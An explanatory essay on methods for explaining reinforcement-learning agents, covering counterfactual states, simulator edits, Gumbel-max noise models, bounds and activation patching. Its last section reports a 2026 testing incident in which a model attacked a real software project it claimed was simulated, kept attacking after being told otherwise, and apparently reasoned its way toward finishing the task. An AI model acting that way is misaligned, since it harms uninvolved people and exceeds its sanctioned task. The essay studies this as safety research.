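A failure in a strange state could also mean that the state is too hard for any agent. To rule this out, Gajcin and Dusparic train additional policies that each ignore certain features, and attribute the failure to a false correlation only if one of these policies does much better in the same state. In their experiment, a policy that ignored the other car's movement stopped at the red light. However, the researchers had introduced the fault deliberately, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a known weakness but doesn't measure how often ordinary agents have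 one.

### Is the response to an impossible state arbitrary?

The main objection to impossible states is that the agent never had a chance to learn what to do in them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines an input as out of distribution if it doesn't come from the distribution of the training data. A model's response to such an input depends on random factors, the designer's assumptions and technical settings. The paper argues that an explanation should instead reflect what the model learned from data.

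A very small network shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a robot goes Long if the following sum is positive:

w₁ × Worker + w₂ × Light − 3

In training, Worker and Light are always equal, so only the total w₁ + w₂ affects the robot's behaviour. Standard gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Two robots that differ only in their random starting weights might therefore end up with different final weights, one with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4 and the other with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2. With the light on and no worker, the first gets 4 − 3 = 1 and goes Long, while the second gets 2 − 3 = −1 and goes Short.

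The objection is therefore right that the response to an impossible state doesn't show what experience taught the robot, since its experience was the same either way. But an engineer usually wants to know how this particular robot works, and its weights determine that regardless of where they came from. If the bulb burns out, only the first robot will go Short past the worker.

The objection is stronger when the input contains something entirely new. The robots have seen the light on and an empty corridor, but never together. By contrast, some methods explain a language model by replacing words with a placeholder that never appears in its training data. Covering part of a game screen with a grey patch is similar. If the action changes, the network may be reacting to the patch rather than to the absence of what it covers.

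### Editing the game instead of the picture

Researchers can avoid such patches by changing the state inside the simulator and letting the game draw the new screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe how the game state determines the pixels, which determine the network's output, which determines the action. Researchers usually make saliency maps, which mark influential pixels, by blurring, masking or recolouring parts of the image, which bypasses the game. Atrey and colleagues instead intervene on the game state, using versions of Atari games that let them set the position of every object.

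They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the game state, as an adversarial image does.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept under test. An example is a mirror image of the whole scene.
- A "fat-hand" intervention also changes something relevant that the researcher meant to leave alone.

Atrey and colleagues questioned how other researchers use saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on such maps, 40 of which offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own, based on saliency maps of agents playing two games.

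In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. When a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows, the saliency map highlights the area around the gap, which suggests that the agent aims there. If so, the highlight should move with the gap. Researchers tested this by shifting the bricks sideways and, in another test, also moving the ball and paddle. The highlighting around the gap varied with the gap's location, so the gap alone could not explain it.

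In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in the highlight were 0.04 to 0.27.

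**Watching nearby enemies.** Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the researchers found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its highlighting, although nearer enemies had seemed to be highlighted more. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away also had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish explanations. The evidence is good, though the tests of tunnels and enemies measured the map rather than the agent's actions. The tunnel tests show that the map is a bad reason to believe the agent aims at tunnels, but finding out whether it does would require testing where it sends the ball. The score test did measure behaviour, and showed that the displayed score influenced how well the agent played.

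### What a simulator edit can and can't guarantee

A simulator edit guarantees that the screen correctly shows some game state, but not that play could lead to that state. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use this distinction, dividing states into those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could meet under another policy, and those no policy could reach. The rules must still determine what happens next from an unreachable state, which excludes random pixels.

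In Amidar, the player earns points by filling in the line segments of a grid. Witty and colleagues started a trained agent in its usual position with one segment already filled, which never happens in a real game. Although this put the agent slightly closer to completing the level, its reward fell to about a tenth of normal. In a wider test with one to four filled segments, agents often stayed still. An agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, so the boards were still playable. The normally trained agent must have depended on details of the board that a person would consider unimportant.

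Removing something from a scene means putting something else in its place. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect a diamond and edited its observation to remove the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the agent's estimate of future reward was highest with both present. This suggests the network had learned how the two work together, instead of just associating diamonds with reward.

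The researchers removed a diamond by replacing it with stone. They acknowledge that stone isn't a completely neutral substitute, because the agent can mine it too. Empty ground wouldn't have been neutral either, because it would have opened a path that the diamond had blocked. An engineer can reduce this problem by trying several substitutes and checking that the result doesn't depend on the choice. The network in this study estimates value only for training and doesn't choose the actions, so the same edits could explain an action only if they also changed the policy's output.

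### Choosing the demand to fit the purpose

Validity is necessary whenever an explanation claims that the agent would have acted differently, and it is easy to check by running the agent. Whether the other three demands are necessary depends on what the explanation is for.

Reachability matters most to someone who can still influence what happens. A warehouse operator who wants the robot to take the short route benefits from knowing that it will do so once the worker has left, but also needs to know how long that is likely to take. Someone reviewing a past decision needs a state that was reachable from an earlier moment, as in RACCER-Rewind. Most viewers of a game or passengers in a car can't carry out the suggested actions, so they don't share the loan applicant's reason for wanting a reachable state.

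Plausible counterfactual states are enough for someone who wants to predict what the agent will do in normal operation. The sensor robot and the light robot are interchangeable for that purpose, and an explanation that fits both will not lead to a wrong prediction unless something breaks.

An engineer who wants to know which feature the robot relies on should drop both demands and vary features independently when they normally occur together. The edited state should still combine familiar elements, and the simulator should render it where possible, so that the robot doesn't react to an artifact of the editing. Realism helps people recognise what has changed in an image, but it doesn't replace checking the rules or the agent's action.

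## What would have happened when chance is involved

An engineer can run a policy on an edited state and see which action the robot would have chosen. Working out how a particular trip would have ended is harder, because the ending also depends on chance. Even an engineer who knows every transition probability exactly can't always give an answer.

### The slow robot

Suppose the warehouse robot has a third option at the junction, taking the short corridor slowly. This takes 4 steps instead of 2, and when the worker is there, it lowers the chance of a collision from 0.5 to 0.2. Going slowly past the worker is worth 10 − 4 − 0.2 × 20 = 2 on average, compared with −2 at full speed and 4 for going Long.

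One day, the robot goes Short at full speed past the worker and collides. Would it have collided if it had gone slowly?

The answer should take into account any evidence the collision gives about that particular trip, which a simple "with probability 0.2" does not. To include this evidence, we can sort trips past the worker into four kinds, according to what would happen at each speed. The table shows three ways of dividing trips among these kinds.

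| Kind of trip | Opposed noise | Independent noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision at both speeds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Collision only at full speed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Collision only when slow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No collision at either speed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 0.5 and the first and third rows add up to 0.2, so all three columns match the known probabilities. The robot collided at full speed, so its trip was one of the first two kinds. The chance that it would also have collided if it had gone slowly is therefore the first row divided by 0.5, which gives 0, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the column.

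Each column corresponds to a different link between the noise behind the two actions:

- **Shared noise.** A single random number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, decides the outcome at both speeds. The robot collides at full speed if U is below 0.5 and when slow if U is below 0.2. The collision shows that U was below 0.5, and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of that range leads to a slow collision. U might represent how alert the worker is.
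- **Independent noise.** Each speed has its own random number. The collision at full speed provides no information about the other number, so the answer stays at 0.2.
- **Opposed noise.** The robot collides at full speed if U is below 0.5 and when slow if U is above 0.8. No value of U does both, so the answer is 0. This would fit a worker who steps across the corridor just once. If he is in the way of a fast robot, he has gone by the time a slow one would arrive.

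The choice of link can change which action looks best in hindsight. A slow trip earns 6 without a collision and −14 with one, so on this trip going slowly would have earned an average of 6, 2 or −2, depending on the link. Going Long would certainly have earned 4, so it was the best option unless the noise is opposed, in which case going slowly was better.

More data would not answer the question. The robot can make each trip at only one speed, so nobody ever observes which of the four kinds a trip belonged to. A million trips at each speed would only make the estimates of 0.5 and 0.2 more precise.

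Replaying the trip in a simulator with the same random numbers gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how the program uses those numbers. If it draws one number and compares it with the collision probability for the chosen speed, every speed shares the same noise and the answer is 0.4. If it draws a separate number for each speed, the answer is 0.2.

### The Gumbel-max model

Many researchers who need a single answer use the model that Oberst and Sontag (2019) propose in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. It gives every possible next state j a score and selects the state with the highest one:

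next state = the j with the largest value of log P(j | s, a) + g_j

P(j | s, a) is the transition probability, and each g_j is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. A program can compute one as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Statisticians already knew that this rule selects each state j with probability P(j | s, a). Oberst and Sontag turn it into a causal model by keeping the same g_j values when the action changes.

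In the corridor, let g_c and g_n be the Gumbel numbers for a collision and for no collision. At full speed the two outcomes are equally likely, so the robot collides if g_c − g_n is above 0. When it goes slowly, it collides only if g_c − g_n is above log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The difference exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + eˣ), which gives a collision probability of 0.5 at full speed and 0.2 at slow speed. Any difference above 1.39 is also above 0, so every slow collision is also a collision at full speed. Given a collision at full speed, the probability that the robot would also have collided going slowly is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

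With more outcomes, a program usually estimates the answer by sampling noise that is consistent with what happened. The simplest way is to draw sets of g_j at random and discard those that would have led to a different outcome. A faster way discards nothing:

1. Draw the winning score from a standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the state that actually occurred.
2. Draw scores for the other states from Gumbel distributions shifted by their log probabilities and cut off at the winning score.
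3. Subtract each state's log probability from its score to recover g_j.
4. Add the log probabilities for the alternative action and see which state wins.

Repeating these steps many times gives the probability of each counterfactual outcome.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because other models that match the same probabilities can give strange answers. In their example, one action led to state 2, and they ask where a second action would have led. The second action has the same probability of leading to state 2 as the first (0.25) and a lower probability of leading to state 3 (0.25 instead of 0.3). Yet one model that fits all these probabilities implies that the second action would have led to state 3.

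They rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action could have led to outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. The Gumbel-max model meets this condition because the g_j stay fixed, so j can overtake i only if its log probability rises relative to that of i.

With only two outcomes, stability determines the answer. If a trip at full speed did not end in a collision, then in a stable model the robot would not have collided when going slowly either, because going slowly multiplies the probability of no collision by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and that of a collision by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The third row of the table must therefore be 0 and the first row 0.2, so the answer is 0.4 in every stable model.

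### An assumption that data cannot test

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max model from other models with the same transition probabilities, so any argument for using it has to rest on knowledge of the situation. If the worker steps across the corridor just once, stability does not hold and 0.4 is the wrong answer.

Stability can also permit outcomes that experts would exclude. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give the example of a treatment with these results:

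| Outcome | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. That patient could not have had the "bad" outcome with treatment. Stability still allows that outcome, because treatment reduces the probability of "better" and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged.

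With three or more outcomes, stability no longer singles out one model. Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max was the only stable model that could handle any set of probabilities, and Haugh and Singal showed that it isn't. Researchers have proposed several other ways to choose:

- Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, train a model to meet a numerical criterion, such as giving estimates with low variance. This makes the estimates steadier, but a steady estimate can still be wrong.
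- *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-max is the only option if the outcome comes from a Thurstone process, a classic model of choice in which random noise perturbs the value of each option and the highest total wins. This is easier to accept for a language model choosing a word than for a robot and a worker in a corridor.
- Triantafyllou and colleagues use noise monotonicity in their work on the simulated hospital. Somebody ranks the outcomes, and a higher noise value must never lead to a lower-ranked outcome. This determines the counterfactual, but only for the chosen ranking. In Oberst and Sontag's example, one ranking implies that the other action would have led to state 3, and another implies state 4.

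A doubtful counterfactual can still help find cases to review. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on records of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, after removing glucose levels and diabetes status. Standard evaluation methods wrongly rated this policy above the one used to treat the patients. They then used the Gumbel-max model to find patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. These were about 10% of the total. One patient's record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A doctor could spot this fault without believing that the patient would have lived.

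### Bounds over every compatible model

Researchers can report the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, instead of choosing one model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) do this in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. In their method, each possible value of the noise is a list of where every action in every state would lead, like the four kinds of trip. A causal model divides probability among these lists in a way that matches the known transition probabilities.

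Searching all such models directly is hopeless in most tasks. With 10 states and 4 actions there are already 10⁴⁰ lists. Lally and colleagues prove that the search always reduces to short formulas. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, and q the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the limits are:

lowest = max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p)
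highest = min(1, q / p)

For the slow robot, p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, so the answer lies between 0 and 0.4. If the collision at full speed had been almost certain, with p = 0.9, the range would be only 0.11 to 0.22. A collision that nearly always happens reveals little about the particular trip, so the answer stays close to 0.2.

Such ranges are often too wide to be useful, especially when they build up over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. One is stability, and the other is counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

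- Observing an outcome can't make it less likely under another action.
- An outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely under another action.

With both assumptions, the range for the slow robot narrows to between 0.2 and 0.4. Only monotonicity narrows it, because Lally and colleagues apply stability just to the transition that occurred. If they also applied it to trips that ended well, the result would be exactly 0.4. Monotonicity also excludes the worker who crosses once, since there a collision at full speed makes a slow collision less likely. Lally and colleagues say that users can drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't hold.

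One argument for monotonicity is an example in which Gumbel-max seems to go wrong. An agent moved from state 0 to state 1, when it could equally well have ended up in state 0 or state 2. The task is to work out where it would have gone if it had started in state 1 instead. State 1 normally leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The observed move seems to give no reason to change these probabilities, but Gumbel-max changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. With both assumptions, the bounds leave them at exactly 0.4 and 0.6. Without assumptions, each could be anything from 0 to 1.

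The researchers measured the average width of the bounds in five tasks, leaving out outcomes that the bounds rule out entirely. They also compared the calculation's running time with that of Gumbel-max sampling.

| Task | Width, both assumptions | Width, no assumptions | Time, bounds | Time, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 s | 56 s |
| Grid, p = 0.4 (more uncertain) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.34 s | 55 s |
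| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | 7 s | 74 s |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 688 s | 2,940 s |

The bounds were 4 to 251 times faster to compute. Their width depends heavily on how random the task is. In the more uncertain grid, the average range covers more than half the scale from 0 to 1, so it will often be impossible to tell whether an outcome would have happened anyway.

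Lally and colleagues conclude from the small differences between the two width columns that their assumptions are not overly restrictive. But these widths are averages, and the assumptions can have a much larger effect in individual cases. In the three-state example, they narrow the range from the whole scale to a single number.

### When the probabilities are also uncertain

These formulas require exact transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) remove this requirement in a follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They put a confidence interval around each probability and compute bounds that hold for every value in the intervals and every compatible causal model.

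Suppose we can tell from the warehouse logs only that the chance of a collision is between 0.4 and 0.6 at full speed and between 0.15 and 0.25 when slow. Even with both assumptions, the chance that the slow robot would have collided could be anything from 0.15 to about 0.63 (0.25/0.4).

More data reduces this kind of uncertainty but not the uncertainty about the causal model. In one grid task, the researchers calculated bounds on the reward that a better policy would have earned on runs that had followed a worse one. The average lower and upper bounds were 183 and 398 when the probabilities were estimated from 10,000 runs, and 241 and 389 with a million runs. With exact probabilities, the bounds were still 249 and 387.

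The researchers also use the bounds to explain failures. Their program searches for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen level, even in the worst case the bounds allow. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% did. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so an engineer who relied on it might blame a single decision when changing it alone would not have been enough.

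### Verdicts on the past and averages over the future

If chance affected the outcome of a particular past episode, any verdict on that episode, including judgements about actual causes and responsibility, can depend on how the model links noise to outcomes. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Gumbel-max models in their experiments on actual causes, and they warn that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* also uses a Gumbel-max model to search for a similar sequence of actions that would have turned out better.

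Averages over many runs do not depend on how the noise is modelled. For trips that ended in a collision at full speed, the chance of a collision at slow speed is 0 with opposed noise, 0.2 with independent noise and 0.4 with shared noise. For trips that didn't, the chances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Half of the full-speed trips end in a collision, so the average is 0.2 in all three cases. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that averaging the counterfactual rewards over all observed episodes gives the new policy's expected reward under any compatible model. Action values and the expected consequences of a foil are averages of this kind, so they can be computed from the transition probabilities and rewards alone.

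An agent can also learn from counterfactuals without knowing the right causal model. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents by comparing the reward an agent received with the rewards other actions would have brought under the same luck. This helps the agent avoid crediting an action for a reward that came from luck. The researchers note that many causal models fit the same task, but that choosing one arbitrarily still gives updates that are correct on average.

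How a policy responds to a changed input doesn't depend on how the noise behind the agent's choice carries over from the original state to the changed one. This matters only if the policy is stochastic and someone asks which action the agent would have drawn on that particular occasion.

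## Can behaviour alone show why an agent acted?

An engineer can find out how a policy responds to a changed input by running it on that input. It is less clear whether such experiments can show why the agent acted as it did, or whether the engineer has to look inside the network.

Researchers get behavioural evidence by changing the agent's input or environment and recording what the agent does, for example after moving the worker out of the corridor. They get internal evidence by changing an activation while keeping the input the same. Watching an agent's normal behaviour or reading its activations with a probe gives weaker evidence, because the researcher changes nothing.

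Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text becomes part of the model's input, so a researcher who edits it is running a behavioural experiment, even though the text can look like internal evidence.

### Experiments on the environment

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) argue for studying agents from the outside. Their method works for any kind of agent, and its explanations use ordinary concepts, such as "the agent prefers green over red apples". They mention that an analyst could also intervene on an agent's internal state, but they limit themselves to its environment and behaviour.

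The analyst works in four steps:

1. Run the trained agent in test environments and change things to find out which questions are worth asking.
2. Write a structural causal model that contains the competing hypotheses.
3. Estimate any unknown probabilities from simulated runs.
4. Calculate the answers from the model and check them in the simulator.

All the randomness in the simulator comes from a single seed, so the analyst can rewind a run, change one thing and run the simulation again from that point.

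In one of their six cases, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is grass or sand, and in the normal mazes each floor type always goes with the same pill location. Agent A trained only in these mazes, while Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and location. The analyst wants to know whether the pill or the floor guides each agent.

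| Probability of going left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left in a normal maze | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analyst lays the floor that normally goes with "left" | 0.996 | 0.515 |

(The paper's text pairs sand with left, while its results pair grass with left. The conclusion is the same either way.)

In normal mazes, the floor indicates which side the pill is on, so agents A and B behave the same way whether they follow the floor or the pill. The analyst can tell them apart by placing the pill on the left regardless of the floor. The floor then indicates left only about half the time, and agent A goes left about half the time because it follows the floor, whereas agent B follows the pill.

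Behaviour can also show whether an agent stores information internally or in its environment. For instance, an agent might mark the direction of a later left turn by walking along the left wall. To test whether it relies on this marker, the analyst changes the marker partway through the run. If the agent then turns the wrong way, it was relying on the marker. If it still turns correctly, and the analyst has disrupted every possible marker, the information must be inside the agent.

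The method assumes that the analyst has a simulator that can be edited and rewound, and that the causal model includes the right variables. Déletang and colleagues point out that the right variables can be hard to identify. Moving the pill shows that it doesn't guide agent A, but the analyst still has to think of the floor as a possible cause. Déletang and colleagues used simple gridworlds, but argue that the same methods carry over to more complex settings if the experiments have suitable controls.

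The resulting explanations are described as mechanistic, which is fair if the mechanism is that the floor determines the turn. The experiments do not show what the network computes between seeing the floor and turning.

### Two robots with identical behaviour

Some differences between agents leave no trace in behaviour. Suppose a warehouse has 30 junctions like the one in the earlier examples. A robot's input consists of the junction's number, whether the worker is in the short corridor and whether the light is on, which makes 30 × 2 × 2 = 120 states. Two robots go Long whenever the worker is there and Short otherwise:

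- The simulating robot estimates what each route would lead to. It stores the number of steps, the chance of a collision (0.5) and the penalty for one (20). With the worker present, it computes −2 for Short and 4 for Long, and takes the route with the higher number.
- The table robot looks up the state in a list of 120 entries, each containing "Long" or "Short".

The table robot and the simulating robot give the same action for every input, so an experiment that only chooses inputs and records actions can't tell them apart. Testing them in states that can't normally occur doesn't help either, although it did distinguish the sensor robot from the light robot. The simulating robot might take longer to respond, but a designer could make the table robot wait.

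An internal intervention distinguishes the simulating robot from the table robot. An engineer can change the simulating robot's stored penalty from 20 to 5. Short is then worth 10 − 2 − 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 with the worker present, and the robot goes Short at all 30 junctions. No single number in the table robot has this effect, because changing one entry changes the route in only one state.

A lookup table is a less plausible explanation when the task is large. Chess has far more possible positions than any network has parameters, so no network can store a move for each one. If a network plays well in positions it has never met, we can infer from its behaviour and size that it is doing something more general. But it could still be matching patterns instead of looking ahead, which is why researchers patched activations related to future moves inside the chess network.

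### When the difference matters

A customer who asks why the robot went Long may not care which robot it was. The explanation "The worker was in the corridor, and otherwise it would have gone Short" is true of both robots, but "It expected that it might hit the worker" is true only of the simulating robot. The table robot did not estimate the chance of a collision on that trip, although collisions during training may have determined the entries in its table.

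The difference becomes practical when something changes:

- **Further training.** The company moves the workers into alcoves, where the chance of a collision is only 0.1. Short is now better everywhere. Once the simulating robot has lowered its estimate below 0.2 from trips at a few junctions, it goes Short at all 30. The table robot has to relearn each junction separately.
- **Damage.** If a fault sets the simulating robot's chance of a collision to 0, it will drive past workers at every junction. A fault in one table entry causes a mistake in only one state.
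- **New states.** The company builds a junction where the long route takes 14 steps, so Long is worth −4. The simulating robot, once it has the new lengths, goes Short past the worker, because −2 is higher. The table robot has no entry for this junction.

The last case should worry a safety engineer because both robots seem to follow the rule "never go Short past a worker" in all 120 original states, but the simulating robot has no such rule. It avoided workers only because the detour had little downside.

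The new junction also shows how far behavioural testing can go. The engineer could have discovered the simulating robot's policy by lengthening the long route in a simulator. Behavioural tests fail completely to distinguish two agents only when the agents agree on every possible input, and nobody can check that for most real agents. More often, the agents agree on every input tested so far, and a better-chosen test would distinguish them.

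### An idle pathway and an unusual activation

Internal evidence can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines a form of activation patching that replaces only part of the information in a group of activations, such as their sum. The paper shows that such a patch can activate a usually dormant pathway and so change the network's output as a researcher's theory predicts, even though the patched part normally has no influence.

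A network with three units is enough to illustrate this:

- A := Worker, but no later part of the network reads A
- B := 0 in every normal run, although the output reads it
- C := Worker
- Result := C + 2B, and the robot goes Long if the result is above 0.5

Only C matters in normal operation. Suppose a researcher believes that the sum A + B carries the network's information about the worker. With the worker present, the sum and the difference A − B are both 1. In an empty corridor, the sum is 0. The researcher sets the sum to 0 and leaves the difference at 1, so A becomes 0.5 and B becomes −0.5. The result is 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, just as in an empty corridor, and the robot goes Short.

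The experiment worked because B took a value it never has in normal operation, even though the result seems to confirm the theory. Patching A alone or B alone from the empty corridor would have changed nothing, while patching C alone would have sent the robot Short. Makelov and colleagues explore what further evidence a researcher needs before claiming that the network uses the patched part. They do not conclude that this kind of patching is inherently unsuitable.

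Other methods also create unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tests three common ones: patching activations along the average difference between two conditions, using sparse autoencoders, and DAS, which searches for directions in the activations that correspond to a variable in a causal model. The paper compares altered and natural activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest amount of movement needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Activations can diverge in this way even when the network behaves as the researcher predicted.

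This divergence is similar to the problem with impossible counterfactual states, but it occurs inside the network and is harder to spot, because nobody can recognise an impossible list of activations by looking at it. A conclusion may still be right despite the divergence, because the network may handle the unusual values normally. But the divergence makes controls necessary, such as the random edits in the Sokoban study.

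### Backup components

Patching can also miss a component that does matter, if another one takes over when it fails. Suppose C sends the robot Long when it detects the worker, and D does the same job only when C is silent:

- C := Worker
- D := 1 if Worker = 1 and C = 0, otherwise 0
- Result := C + D

With the worker present, C is 1 and D is 0. If a researcher sets C to 0, D changes to 1 and the robot still goes Long, so C appears to have no effect.

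This case has the same structure as the one in which the red robot enters the aisle first, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition handles it the same way. With D held at its actual value of 0, setting C to 0 lowers the result to 0, so C is the actual cause. This test works only if the researcher knows or suspects that D exists. Researchers can look for backups by recording which other activations change after an ablation.

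### Several accounts of the same activations

Even a clean intervention can fit incompatible accounts. Suppose a network passes just one number to its output, 6 when the worker is present and −4 when the corridor is empty, and the robot goes Long if the number is positive. Here are two possible accounts:

- The number is the value of Long minus the value of Short. This fits, since 4 − (−2) = 6 and 4 − 8 = −4.
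- The number is an alarm that is positive when the worker is there. The robot never estimates what either route is worth.

Swapping the number between runs can't show which account is right, because both predict the same route after every swap. A researcher can instead make the long route 2 steps longer and read the number again. The number should fall from 6 to 4 if it represents the difference in value, but stay at 6 if it is a simple alarm. This experiment combines a change to the environment with a measurement inside the network.

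The problem gets worse when researchers may use any formula, however complicated, to translate activations into the variables of their account. Suppose a network's first layer only copies its input, but a researcher claims that the robot has already chosen its route in that layer. A sufficiently complicated formula can calculate the final route from the layer's activations, but then the formula performs the calculation that the account attributes to the network. To "set the route to Short", the researcher replaces the layer's activations with those from any state in which the robot goes Short, and the rest of the network then outputs Short. The claim would pass every such test for any deterministic network whose first layer copies its input.

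Researchers can guard against this by allowing only simple translations, such as a weighted sum of the activations. But a network may not store its variables in such a simple form, so this restriction could rule out a true account. They can also try the same procedure on an untrained network. If the account fits that network equally well, the fit is not evidence of what the agent learned.

### Replaying an attack on a real software project

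A recent incident shows how much behavioural experiments can establish about a far more complex agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of language models. During one test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried but failed to get malicious code into a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, it described these people as simulated.

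One explanation is that the model attacked because it mistook the people for part of the exercise. If so, telling it that they aren't should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers stopped the run just before the model submitted its code and added to the summary up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions.

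With about four added statements, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic ran its own replays. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report, gives the figures:

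| Starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early in the run | Model's earlier reasoning now mentions possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| During the attack | Transcript now shows that the developers are real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

Anthropic suggests that the model had a kind of "momentum". This could explain why the added facts had no effect in AISI's replays, which began when the attack was already well advanced. But Anthropic's early replays also used a different edit, made in the model's own reasoning. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of the edit itself, researchers would have to make the same edits at both points.

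### What the replays showed about motive

The replays are strong evidence against the explanation that the model simply mistook the maintainer for unreal. At the point where AISI resumed the run, telling the model that the maintainer was real changed its answers but did not prevent the attack. The prohibition made a large difference, but the researchers tested it together with the 16 statements, so the result doesn't show whether it would have worked alone.

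The replays do not show what the model took to be true while it was attacking. Its answers and its attacks come from separate runs with different prompts, and a model might state a fact when asked but not use it during a long task. The answers also depend on the question. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their attacks.

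Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which here means reaching whatever conclusion would allow it to carry on with its task. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that human programmers also use with AI assistants. Their case has two main parts:

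- Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.
- All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and none supported the conclusion that he was real.

The second point could also be explained without a motive. Hacking exercises usually have simulated targets, so a model that had learned to expect this could make errors in the same direction. A fixed expectation fits less well with the finding that the model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, but momentum would also fit that finding. The researchers think the bias was probably towards completing the task, but say that this is difficult to analyse.

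Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The investigators relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. Bot Mutiny's account of its methods describes replays, edited transcripts, comparisons between models and automatic classifiers, but no measurements of activations or interventions on them. The momentum hypothesis, as reported there, therefore has only behavioural support.

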